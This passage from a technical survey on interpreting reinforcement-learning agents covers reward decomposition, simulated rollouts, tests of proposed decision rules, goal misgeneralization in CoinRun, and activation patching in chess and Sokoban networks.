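Yau and colleagues tested the method on blackjack, a taxi game and a pole-balancing task. In blackjack, with a total of 10 against the dealer's 7, the map showed that the agent expected to keep drawing until it reached a high total. Another agent, trained on a small, fixed set of recorded experience, stopped drawing too early, and its map showed that it overestimated the risk of going over 21. Simulating new games would not reveal this error, because the simulator would deal cards with their true probabilities.

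The ambiguity in the proof also occurred in the taxi game. The maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different, equally good routes. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

The method is best suited to small problems. For pole balancing, Yau and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 162 states with two actions each, so the map for a single action has 324 entries. For problems with far too many states, such as a card game, they suggest recording a few meaningful concepts instead, such as whether a chess piece is pinned. A neural network can also learn the map, but the map may then no longer match the Q-values exactly, and the comparisons in the taxi game were less clear with this approach.

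The map summarizes what the agent learned from, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) also explains single actions by their expected outcomes, but focuses on when those outcomes occur.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

Many reward schemes add up several kinds of reward, such as points for winning and penalties for wasted fuel. *Reward decomposition* trains a separate value function for each kind. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total value, but a person interpreting the policy can see how much each kind of reward contributes to that total.

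Suppose a hypothetical card game has five kinds of reward, and an agent prefers a low pair to four of a kind, which counts as a bomb:

| Type of reward | Low pair | Four of a kind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 6.0 | 3.0 | +3.0 |
| Penalty for cards left at the end | −1.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| Penalty for passing | −0.8 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Bonus for bombs | 0.8 | 4.0 | −3.2 |
| Bonus for finishing quickly | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
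| Total | 5.7 | 3.8 | +1.9 |

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, call the last column a reward difference explanation. Since a long list of differences can overwhelm a reader, they also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps only the most important ones:

1. Add up the disadvantages of the preferred action. Here they total 3.2 + 0.3 = 3.5.
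2. Add its advantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed this total. Winning contributes only 3.0, so the explanation also needs the 2.0 from having fewer cards left.
3. Leave out the smallest advantage just used. This leaves 3.0.
4. Add the disadvantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed that figure. The bomb bonus is enough, at 3.2.

The agent prefers the low pair because playing it brings more expected points from winning and a smaller expected penalty for leftover cards. Both advantages are needed to justify the choice, because the lost bomb bonus outweighs the extra points from winning. If the preferred action is better for every type of reward, the method returns no reasons, since there is no disadvantage to outweigh.

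Such an explanation does not show why the low pair should lead to more wins. It also cannot divide the expected reward into components if the only reward is for winning or losing, as in the win-trained version of DouZero.

### Components that assume different futures

The component values are only correct if they are all calculated for the same future actions. An earlier method, the *hybrid reward architecture* (HRA), trains each component as if the agent will later pursue that type of reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a grid with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster. When the HRA agent was directly below the treasure, it walked into a wall until the game ended. Its gold component was calculated as if it would go on to collect the gold, and its treasure component as if it would take the treasure. Taking the treasure ends the game, so the total for that move left out the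 gold. The totals for the other three moves, including walking into the wall, counted both.

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the next action with the highest total value and use it to update every component. They prove that this converges to the correct component values when the program stores them in a table. In the grid, a version that used networks learned values very close to the exact ones, while HRA's values were far off.

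Juozapaitis and colleagues also applied the method to Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The reward includes a bonus for landing, penalties for crashing and using fuel, and shaping rewards for things like moving slowly and being close to the landing pad. The shaping rewards almost entirely determined the agent's choices, even near the ground, where the researchers expected avoiding a crash to matter most. If the values were exact, potential-based shaping would cancel out of the differences between actions' values. A large difference in a shaping component is therefore a sign that the shaping can change the agent's choices or that the estimates are wrong.

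Separate components also reveal some errors that an overall Q-value could easily hide. In Lunar Lander, HRA gave large positive values to components that could only be penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the training algorithm, which produced small positive errors that later updates amplified.

The main disadvantage is that the agent has to learn the components during training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic agents. For an agent that is already trained, an interpreter with a simulator can play out each action and average each type of reward separately. This gives the actual expected rewards, which may differ from the agent's estimates.

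### Do these explanations help people?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people who had not studied computer science or AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack. One group saw only the game. The others also saw heat maps of what influenced the agent's values, bars showing the value of each reward component, or both. At 14 points, participants predicted the agent's next attack before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded their descriptions.

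Only the group that saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. When Anderson and colleagues combined the groups, people who had seen the bars did significantly better than those who had not, but the evidence for the heat maps was weaker.

The explanations did not reliably help people predict what the agent would do. Accuracy varied between decisions and did not improve over the session. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. The group with both explanations accounted for 63% of the cases in which participants ran out of time, and some of them found the amount of information confusing.

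The bars did reveal a flaw in the agent's values. It had learned with Sarsa, so its estimates included the effects of continued exploration, such as sometimes attacking its allies at random. The agent therefore predicted large penalties for harming allies even when evaluating good attacks on enemies, although it no longer explored once training was finished. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars.

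*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two larger online studies. The researchers trained agents with different priorities and asked participants which of two rewards each agent prioritized, for example driving fast or staying in the right lane. Participants saw either states selected by HIGHLIGHTS or randomly chosen ones. Half saw short videos, and half saw still images with reward bars.

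The bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies, one with 127 people and a highway driving game, the other with 159 people and Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only without the bars. People who saw the bars gave more correct answers than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied.

These results probably overstate how much the bars would help with other questions. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have suited the task too well, since participants had to compare the same rewards the bars displayed. In Pac-Man, the researchers also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values.

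Both studies used HRA, in which the agent chooses an action by adding up the values shown in the bars. The bars therefore accurately show what determines its choice, but they may not show the reward it will receive, because each component assumes different future play. A participant could identify the agent's priorities correctly and still be wrong about what it will achieve.

### Tracking game factors instead of rewards

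da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games*, built a test environment for the card game Magic: The Gathering. One of their agents tracks six factors, which they chose by hand from the game's strategy. They include the player's lead in life points, the strength of its creatures compared with the opponent's, and whether it holds a card that can remove a threat.

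For each factor, a separate critic predicts how much the factor will change over the rest of the game. The *per-factor advantage* is the change that follows an action minus the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic predicts that the agent's lead in life points will fall by 2, but the lead rises by 1 after the agent attacks. Without discounting, the attack's advantage for this factor is 3.

These numbers are easy to relate to the game because they measure changes in life points, cards or creature strength, but they are not parts of a Q-value and don't add up to the expected reward. The agent is based on PPO, so it uses advantages only during training, not to choose actions afterwards. An advantage is available only for the action the agent took, so it can't be used to rank the alternatives.

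The new agent won more often than ordinary PPO with two of five decks and less often with the other three. With the slow Azorius Control deck, for example, it won 25.6% of games compared with PPO's 20.6%, but with Domain Ramp it won 12.2% compared with PPO's 20.6%. These results come from only two training runs per deck.

In a diagnostic with another deck, the life-point lead received most of the credit for the agent's actions, but it may not have mattered most. The formula for sharing out credit multiplies each advantage by a learned weight, so factors with larger ranges can get more credit unless the weights compensate. The life-point lead can range from −20 to 20, while a factor for how efficiently the players use their resources ranges from −1 to 1.

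### Splitting the value by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, divide a value according to when the rewards should arrive. Their example is a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4 points. With a discount of 0.95, the values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. The discounted rewards at each step are:

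| Direction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone prefers to fly down only because three of the coins arrive earlier than the chest.

To learn these figures, the network needs one output for each of the next N rewards and another for everything after that. It can also group steps, so that six outputs cover the next 30 rewards in blocks of five. Towers and colleagues added the extra outputs to existing DQN agents for three Atari games and retrained them. The retrained agents approached the performance of the originals. But retraining produces a new network, so the interpreter should check that the new network ranks actions the same way as the original agent before using it to explain that agent.

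The method still shows only averages, so the certain reward of 1 and the even chance of 2 or 0 would look identical if they arrived at the same time. But if the interpreter knows that a reward is always worth exactly 1, an expected reward of 0.5 before discounting means that the agent estimates a 50% chance of getting it.

### Simulating what comes next

With a simulator, an interpreter can examine an agent's possible futures without retraining it. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents SPOT, a method that builds a tree of these futures. In each state, SPOT samples actions from the agent's probabilities, counts how often each one comes up, and simulates the next state for each different action. It then repeats this from the new states. In the paper's test, SPOT sampled 100 actions per state and looked three steps ahead.

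For agents that choose by action value, SPOT first converts the values into probabilities using softmax with a temperature of 1. This can misrepresent a greedy agent. Suppose DouZero's only options were leading a 3 (54%) and leading a 4 (46%). If 100 actions were sampled, the 4 would come up more often than the 3 about 18% of the time, although DouZero would always lead the 3. An interpreter can avoid this by using the greedy action for the main branch and adding the alternatives separately. SPOT also simulates only one next state for each action, so in a card game the tree could depend on a single lucky draw.

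Gozlan and Goldman tested SPOT only on a PPO agent that controls traffic lights, so they did not test the conversion from Q-values. They blocked a lane beyond the range of the agent's sensors, so the agent's observations showed normal traffic while a queue built up. At one point during the blockage, SPOT recommended that a human operator override the agent's choice because another signal phase led to better results in the simulation. About four minutes later, it recommended trusting the agent. They have not yet tested whether SPOT helps operators make better decisions.

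The warning was possible because the simulator included the blocked lane. The agent did not expect the delay, since its input contained no sign of the queue. Simulations show what will happen if the simulator is accurate, while belief maps and component values show what the agent learned to predict. In the blackjack example, by contrast, the agent's predictions explain why it stopped drawing too early better than a simulation with the true odds would. When the predictions and the simulation disagree, an explanation of the agent's choice should use the predictions, and a judgment of whether the choice is good should use the simulation.

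### "Why not that action?"

People often want to know why an agent did not do something else. Action values can be used to answer only a narrow version of this question, because each one is calculated as if the agent deviates once and then returns to its usual policy. The person asking may have a different plan in mind. For example, someone who asks why a card-playing agent isn't more aggressive is probably not asking about a single aggressive move followed by the usual cautious play.

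Suppose an agent's usual move has a value of 0.30. Sacrificing a strong card has a value of 0.10 if the agent then plays as usual, but would have a value of 0.45 if the agent followed it with an attack it never normally makes. The list of values correctly puts the sacrifice 0.20 below the usual move, even though sacrificing the card and then attacking would be 0.15 better than the usual move.

This can happen only if the agent's policy is not optimal, since an optimal agent would make the attack. For an optimal agent, the gap is the smallest loss from any plan that starts with the other action. The actual loss may be much larger if the plan includes further mistakes.

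Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system that lets users ask about longer deviations in ordinary language. Language models interpret the question, run the appropriate analysis and explain the results. The system needs a simulator and the trained policy, but it does not retrain the agent. It offers three kinds of alternative:

- **A different action.** The user can ask what would happen if the agent held an action for a certain period, such as keeping a pump at 2.5 volts.
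- **A different style.** "More conservative" makes the agent's actions change more slowly. With a setting of 0.3, if the pump is at 2 volts and the policy calls for 4, the pump moves 30% of the way, to 2.6.
- **A different policy.** A language model writes code for a new controller, such as one that only switches between two levels, and other models check and correct it.

The system then simulates the original and the alternative and compares the resulting states and rewards. It can also rewrite the reward function so that it reports each type of reward separately.

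Kim and colleagues tested their system on an agent that controls water levels in four connected tanks. Using GPT-4.1 with a few examples in the prompt, the system recognized the question type 97.5% of the time on a set of 90 questions. They judged the explanations from a few examples and did not test them with users.

One of those examples shows the advantage of simulating a different plan. The water level in one tank at first moved away from its target, and the user asked what would happen if the agent did the opposite. In the simulation, this fixed the problem in the first tank but worsened a similar one in the second, and overall control was poorer. The gap between two Q-values would have shown how much expected return a single deviation would lose, but not the effect on the second tank.

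An answer of this kind should specify the alternative plan, how long the agent follows it, and which policy takes over afterward. In games with chance, it also needs enough rollouts of both plans to distinguish a real difference from luck. Showing that the alternative has a bad consequence still does not prove that the agent avoids it for that reason, since the agent may never have tried that plan in training. To support the claim that the consequence explains the choice, the interpreter would have to change the situation so that the consequence disappears and see whether the agent's choice changes too.

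## Testing a proposed decision rule

A top-action list can be accurate, stable across training runs and confirmed by rollouts, and still fit several rules. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of ten squares, with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and a discount of 0.9. The agent is on square 5 and the coin is on square 10, so moving right has a value of 6.56 and moving left 5.31. One network might compute these values from the distance to the coin, and another from the distance to the right end of the corridor. If the coin is on square 10 in every training level, both networks produce the same list in every state, and we can't tell which rule the agent uses by reading more lists.

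Moving the coin to square 2 distinguishes the two rules. The first network now gives moving left a value of 8.10 and moving right 6.56. The second still gives 5.31 for left and 6.56 for right.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. They trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. *Goal misgeneralization* is the name for this kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations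 but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

The share of coins an agent collects may not show whether it is looking for them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that cycled randomly through three rightward moves got it in 55.50% by running into it. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it could avoid monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right wall while the coin was visible behind it.

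Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would collect it by accident. Their agents collected it somewhat more often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. The coin may therefore have influenced them slightly, and "go right" may be most of the rule but not all of it.

A few training levels that differ from the rest can change which rule an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, however, varying the cheese's position near the upper right corner helped less, and the agent kept relying on location until the cheese was spread over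 quite a large region.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their worst-case *regret*, which is how far an agent's return falls short of the best achievable. Failing in a few rare levels barely changes an agent's average reward but raises its worst-case regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralization than ordinary training on random levels, although they didn't always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

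An interpreter who has the training levels can check which features always occurred together. If the coin was always by the wall, the training record can't show whether the agent's rule is "go to the coin" or "go to the wall".

### Different rules in the actor and the critic

CoinRun also shows that action values constructed from a critic can point to a rule the agent does not follow.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's values for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. Instead, the agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time.

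The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being next to the wall. In training, the two rules favored the same moves because the wall was at the right end. Values constructed from the critic would have matched the agent's behavior in training levels, but an interpreter using them would have made the wrong prediction for the permeable wall.

### Which rule an agent is likely to learn

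When several rules fit the training levels, the agent may not learn the one a person would expect. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in a larger experiment. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Shape usually influenced the choice more than color. The difference between the two studies suggests that an interpreter can't assume agents generally prefer one kind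 of feature.

Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict the agent's choices in pairs they had left out. The predictions were right for about 90% of these pairs. Preferences from the first goal often persisted after the agent had trained on the second, and if the two goals shared a feature, agents learned to value the second goal's other feature less. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences, so an interpreter should look at the earlier stages of training as well as the last one.

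A rule can also favor a step on the way to the reward, as in Langosco and colleagues' game with keys and chests. The agent needed one key per chest and earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

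### How to test a rule

Since the lists fit several rules, the interpreter has to find a state in which those rules disagree. The test has five steps:

1. State the proposed rule in terms of information the agent receives.
2. Find a rival rule that fits the same lists.
3. Choose a change to the state for which the two rules predict different rankings or gaps.
4. Make the change, keep everything else as similar as possible, and compute the values of all legal actions again.
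5. Compare the lists before and after, and repeat the test in many states.

The second step is the easiest to skip. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 46 claims about agents' behavior that researchers had based on heat maps of game screens. Forty proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested at all, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, because it isn't clear what observation would disprove it.

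The fourth step is difficult because one change often causes others. Atrey and colleagues use the term *fat-hand* for a change that unintentionally alters something else that matters. Removing a card from an opponent's hand, for example, also brings that opponent closer to winning. Blurring part of a game screen creates a different problem, an image that no state of the game could produce. Atrey and colleagues avoid this by changing the state inside the game program and letting the program draw the new screen.

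The interpreter also needs a control, which is a change of similar size that is irrelevant under both rules. If the control moves the values as much as the relevant change does, the network may just be reacting to an unfamiliar state.

### A proposed test for DouZero's 4

DouZero's preference for leading a 3 over a 4 is a suitable test case. Zha and colleagues suggested that the agent avoids blocking a teammate who might hold an unseen 4. The rival rule is that it simply leads its lowest card.

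A rough calculation can test whether the suggested reason could account for the gap of 0.163. Suppose six cards are unseen, one of them is a 4, and each is equally likely to be the teammate's last card. Suppose also that blocking the teammate lowers the chance of winning from 100% to 50%. Leading the 4 then lowers the chance of winning by one sixth of 50 percentage points, or about 8.3 points. This corresponds to a gap of 0.167, which is close to 0.163, so the explanation is plausible under these assumptions.

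To test it, the interpreter could swap the unseen 4 with a 5 that someone has already played. The record would then show that no other 4 remains, while the number of cards in each hand would stay the same. Every part of the input that describes earlier play has to include the swap, and the earlier moves have to remain legal. A 5 is a good choice because it can beat either lead, so making it unseen should not favor the 3 or the 4. The two rules make these predictions about the gap:

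| Change to the state | "Don't block the teammate" | "Lead the lowest card" |
|---|---|---|
| No other 4 is unseen | Shrinks considerably | Stays about the same |
| Two other 4s are unseen | Grows | Stays about the same |
| The teammate has ten cards left | Shrinks | Stays about the same |
| An unseen 9 and a played 10 change places | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |

The last row is the control. The third row requires a much larger change to the record, so it would be safer to look for real states in which the teammate has many cards.

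The gap is more informative here than the order. Even if every other 4 has been seen, the 3 could still rank first because keeping a 4 leaves the agent with a slightly better hand. If the gap falls from 0.163 to 0.02 and the control swap changes it by only 0.01, the unseen 4 probably explains most of the original gap. If the gap stays at 0.15, the suggested reason is wrong or unimportant. An intermediate gap, such as 0.08, would suggest that each rule describes part of what the network does.

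One altered position is weak evidence, so the interpreter should repeat the test in perhaps 100 states where a peasant has the lead and the teammate has one card. Rollouts from the altered states would separately test whether the gap ought to close. If both leads do equally well in the rollouts but the network still values the 4 far below the 3, it has learned something cruder than the suggested rule.

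### Highlighting the features behind an action

An interpreter with no rule in mind can look for one by removing features one at a time and seeing how the values change. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) developed a method for this, SARFA, in *Explain Your Move*. In chess, SARFA removes a piece, recomputes the agent's action values, and scores how important the piece was for the agent's move.

The method first converts the action values into percentages using softmax with a temperature of 1. Δp is the amount by which the chosen action's percentage falls after the removal. K measures how similar the values of the other actions remain relative to one another, with 1 meaning no change. The score is

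$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p},\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D}$$

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. It compares the other actions' percentages before and after the removal, leaving out the chosen action.

Suppose three actions have values of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent chooses the first:

| Piece removed | New values | Δp | K | Score |
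|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The queen matters a great deal for winning, but it matters equally for all three moves, so its score is zero. This scoring method improves on methods that measure only the change in the chosen action's value, and it follows the same logic as comparing the gaps between action values instead of the values themselves.

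The pawn is a harder case because removing it leaves the chosen move's value unchanged but makes another move better. Puri and colleagues consider such a piece irrelevant to the chosen move and designed K to lower its score. But someone who asks why the agent preferred the first move to the second would want to know about the pawn, because it lowers the second move's value. K also reduces the pawn's score only slightly in this example, and the size of the reduction depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the values were ten times as large, the knight and the pawn would both score almost 1.

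Puri and colleagues tested the highlights on 40 chess players, who each tried to solve 15 puzzles. Players solved 56.67% of puzzles without highlights and 72.41% with SARFA's. With highlights from two earlier methods, they solved only 40.84% and 24.60%, so poor highlights seem to be worse than none. (The paper's text, which calls the second of these methods marginally better than no highlights, contradicts these figures.)

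SARFA can also produce a separate map for each action in a top-action list. In one position, the map for a queen move highlighted a pawn that the move protects, while the maps for the other two moves in the top three did not. Comparing the maps can suggest what distinguishes the top action from the alternatives.

The chess results don't show that SARFA finds the rule inside a trained network. Most of them use Stockfish 10, which calculates values by searching through moves with a hand-designed evaluation. Removing a piece changes the result of that search, so the map mostly shows which pieces matter in the game. The puzzle study measured whether the maps helped people find the right move, not whether people could predict what an agent would do in a new position.

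Puri and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. It only removes things, so it can't show that an empty square mattered. Some removals produce impossible states. It also tests each feature separately, so if two pieces guard the same square, removing either one may change nothing and both may seem unimportant.

### When the highlights mislead

Atrey and colleagues tested three older kinds of heat map on agents that play Atari games. They did not test SARFA, but their method would work for it too.

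In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A well-known explanation of how agents play is that they learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. In one frame, the heat map was bright around the tunnel, which seems to support this explanation. Atrey and colleagues then moved the tunnel sideways, and in another test also moved the ball and paddle. If the agent had learned to look for tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the brightness around the tunnel depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

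In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the heat maps as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, replaced it with random numbers, reset it at intervals or made it count down. The agent did worse to differing degrees, often because it died early, so the display did affect its play. But the heat maps hardly changed, and changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they didn't show how it affected the agent's play.

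The evidence did not support a third explanation, that the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. Enemies close to the player seemed brighter, which suggested this explanation, but measurements over 1,000 frames of the unchanged game showed no substantial correlation between distance and brightness. Moving the enemies also had almost no effect on brightness.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. It is reasonable to treat a top-action list the same way. Either can suggest a rule, which an altered-state test can then check.

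### Surrogates and fidelity

Another way to obtain a rule is to fit a surrogate to many of the agent's choices. *Fidelity* measures how closely the surrogate's actions match the agent's, and a separate play score measures how well the surrogate does when it plays in the agent's place. A surrogate can have high fidelity and still play badly if its few errors occur where a wrong action greatly lowers the score. It can also play well with low fidelity, for example if it usually picks a different but equally good action.

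Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted surrogates to agents that play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. They calculated how much each feature contributed to the agent's choice in many states, using Shapley values, a method from game theory. They grouped states with similar contributions into nine clusters, one for each possible action, and located a boundary point between each pair of clusters. They recorded the action the agent would take at each of these 36 points, then fitted decision trees and two kinds of regression to the results.

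The resulting rules are easy to apply but hard to understand. One tree picks action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. The features are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. A reader can work out the action by hand without learning whether the agent was avoiding a ghost or chasing a pellet. Thirty-six points are also very few for a policy that must handle thousands of different screens.

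In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) replaced the boundary points with every state the agent visited in 1,000 games, paired with the action it took there. They report that the surrogates' play scores stayed competitive. Decision trees generally did best, and linear regression was weakest in most settings. One likely reason is that linear regression treats the action's number as a quantity. If a state could call for action 2 or action 8, the regression may predict action 5, which could be an unrelated move.

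One Ms. Pac-Man agent, trained with A2C, took the same action throughout the recorded games. A surrogate that always outputs this action would have perfect fidelity while ignoring the state. The interpreter should therefore compare a surrogate's fidelity with that of always predicting the agent's most common action. If an agent goes right in 90% of states, a surrogate with 92% fidelity has captured very little else.

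In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) build a surrogate for agents with continuous actions, such as steering, by dividing the states into regions and fitting a simple linear formula in each. They measure fidelity by the average squared difference between the surrogate's action and the agent's, and performance by the ratio of their returns. Across nine control tasks, they report better fidelity, better performance and smaller models than existing methods.

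ORCAID also records the agent's actions in slightly altered versions of the states it visited. This makes the surrogate more reliable when it drifts away from the agent's usual path. But small random changes to the CoinRun training levels would still leave the coin near the right end, so they would probably not show whether the agent's rule is "go right" or "go to the coin".

Even perfect fidelity is limited evidence for a rule, because it shows only that the rule and the agent give the same answers on the inputs tested. In the original CoinRun levels, a surrogate that goes right and one that goes to the coin could both match the agent in every state and have the same play score. Gross and colleagues' taxi networks likewise behaved identically until the task changed. Accepting any nearly optimal action as correct, as in set-valued rule learning, produces simpler rules but makes it even easier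 for a wrong rule to fit.

A surrogate is therefore most useful for making predictions. The interpreter can find states where it and a rival surrogate predict different actions, then check which action the agent chooses in those states.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Researchers can alter a state to test which information affects a choice, but this can't show how the network processes that information. To study the processing, they can change the network's activations, which are the numbers passed from one layer to the next.

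In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with a search, but they used only the network, which outputs a probability for each legal move after a single calculation. They wanted to know whether the network recognizes good moves only from patterns in the current position or also works out what will happen next.

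The network handles each of the 64 squares separately and passes information between them, so researchers can look for information about a move on the squares involved. Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. They counted each side's moves separately, so the third move is the player's own next move after the opponent replies. They then used a technique called *activation patching*:

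1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Change the position slightly, for example by moving one piece, so that the correct move is no longer good.
3. Run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
4. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
5. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

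In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. The network's choice of first move therefore depended on information stored at the destination of a later move.

Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple model given the network's activations predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a model given an untrained network's activations.

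The puzzles were unusually difficult, so these results don't show that the network looks ahead in every position. The results also cover only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves, although the evidence for the seventh was weak. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it considers both.

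A top-action list would show these two moves with probabilities of about 50% each. An interpreter could correctly call this a near-tie but couldn't tell that the network had processed a separate continuation for each move. Cruz adds that even the internal evidence can't settle whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

Reading information from a network's activations is weaker evidence about how it decides than changing them. Cruz could decode the opponent's replies to some extent, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect on the choice when they differed from the player's own. A network may contain information without using it for the decision, or may use it in a way the test doesn't detect.

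### A solution the network finds but does not play

Finding a look-ahead mechanism is still not enough to predict the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at which move the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer favored the correct move but the final output favored another. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

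In one puzzle with a forced checkmate, the network assigned the correct move, a sacrifice, a probability of only 5.8%. The patching tests gave much the same pattern as in solved puzzles, so the network was still processing the winning continuation, though someone who read only the final probabilities might conclude that it had missed the sacrifice. Cutting the single connection that Jenner and colleagues had identified lowered the move's probability further, to 1.0%.

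Leela's network has a second output that estimates the result of the game. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. Action values constructed from this output would therefore usually have ranked the correct move above the chosen one. As with the actor and critic in CoinRun, the two outputs can support different explanations, but only the move probabilities determine what the network plays without search.

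Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the final layers favored safe moves too strongly. To test this, they shifted the network's activations in a direction that reduced its emphasis on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, so the shift changed the chosen move in most of them.

That result supports the explanation but doesn't show exactly how the network rejects the sacrifice. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than recover solutions that earlier layers had found. The preference for safety may still be sensible in normal games, where sacrifices are less often correct than in puzzles.

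### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned this game without a simulator or a built-in search. Under the paper's definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their consequences and uses them to choose what to do.

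For each square, they first looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Linear models could predict both much better from the agent's activations than from the picture of the board. Each model used only the activations for a single square, so it could do little to work out the route itself.

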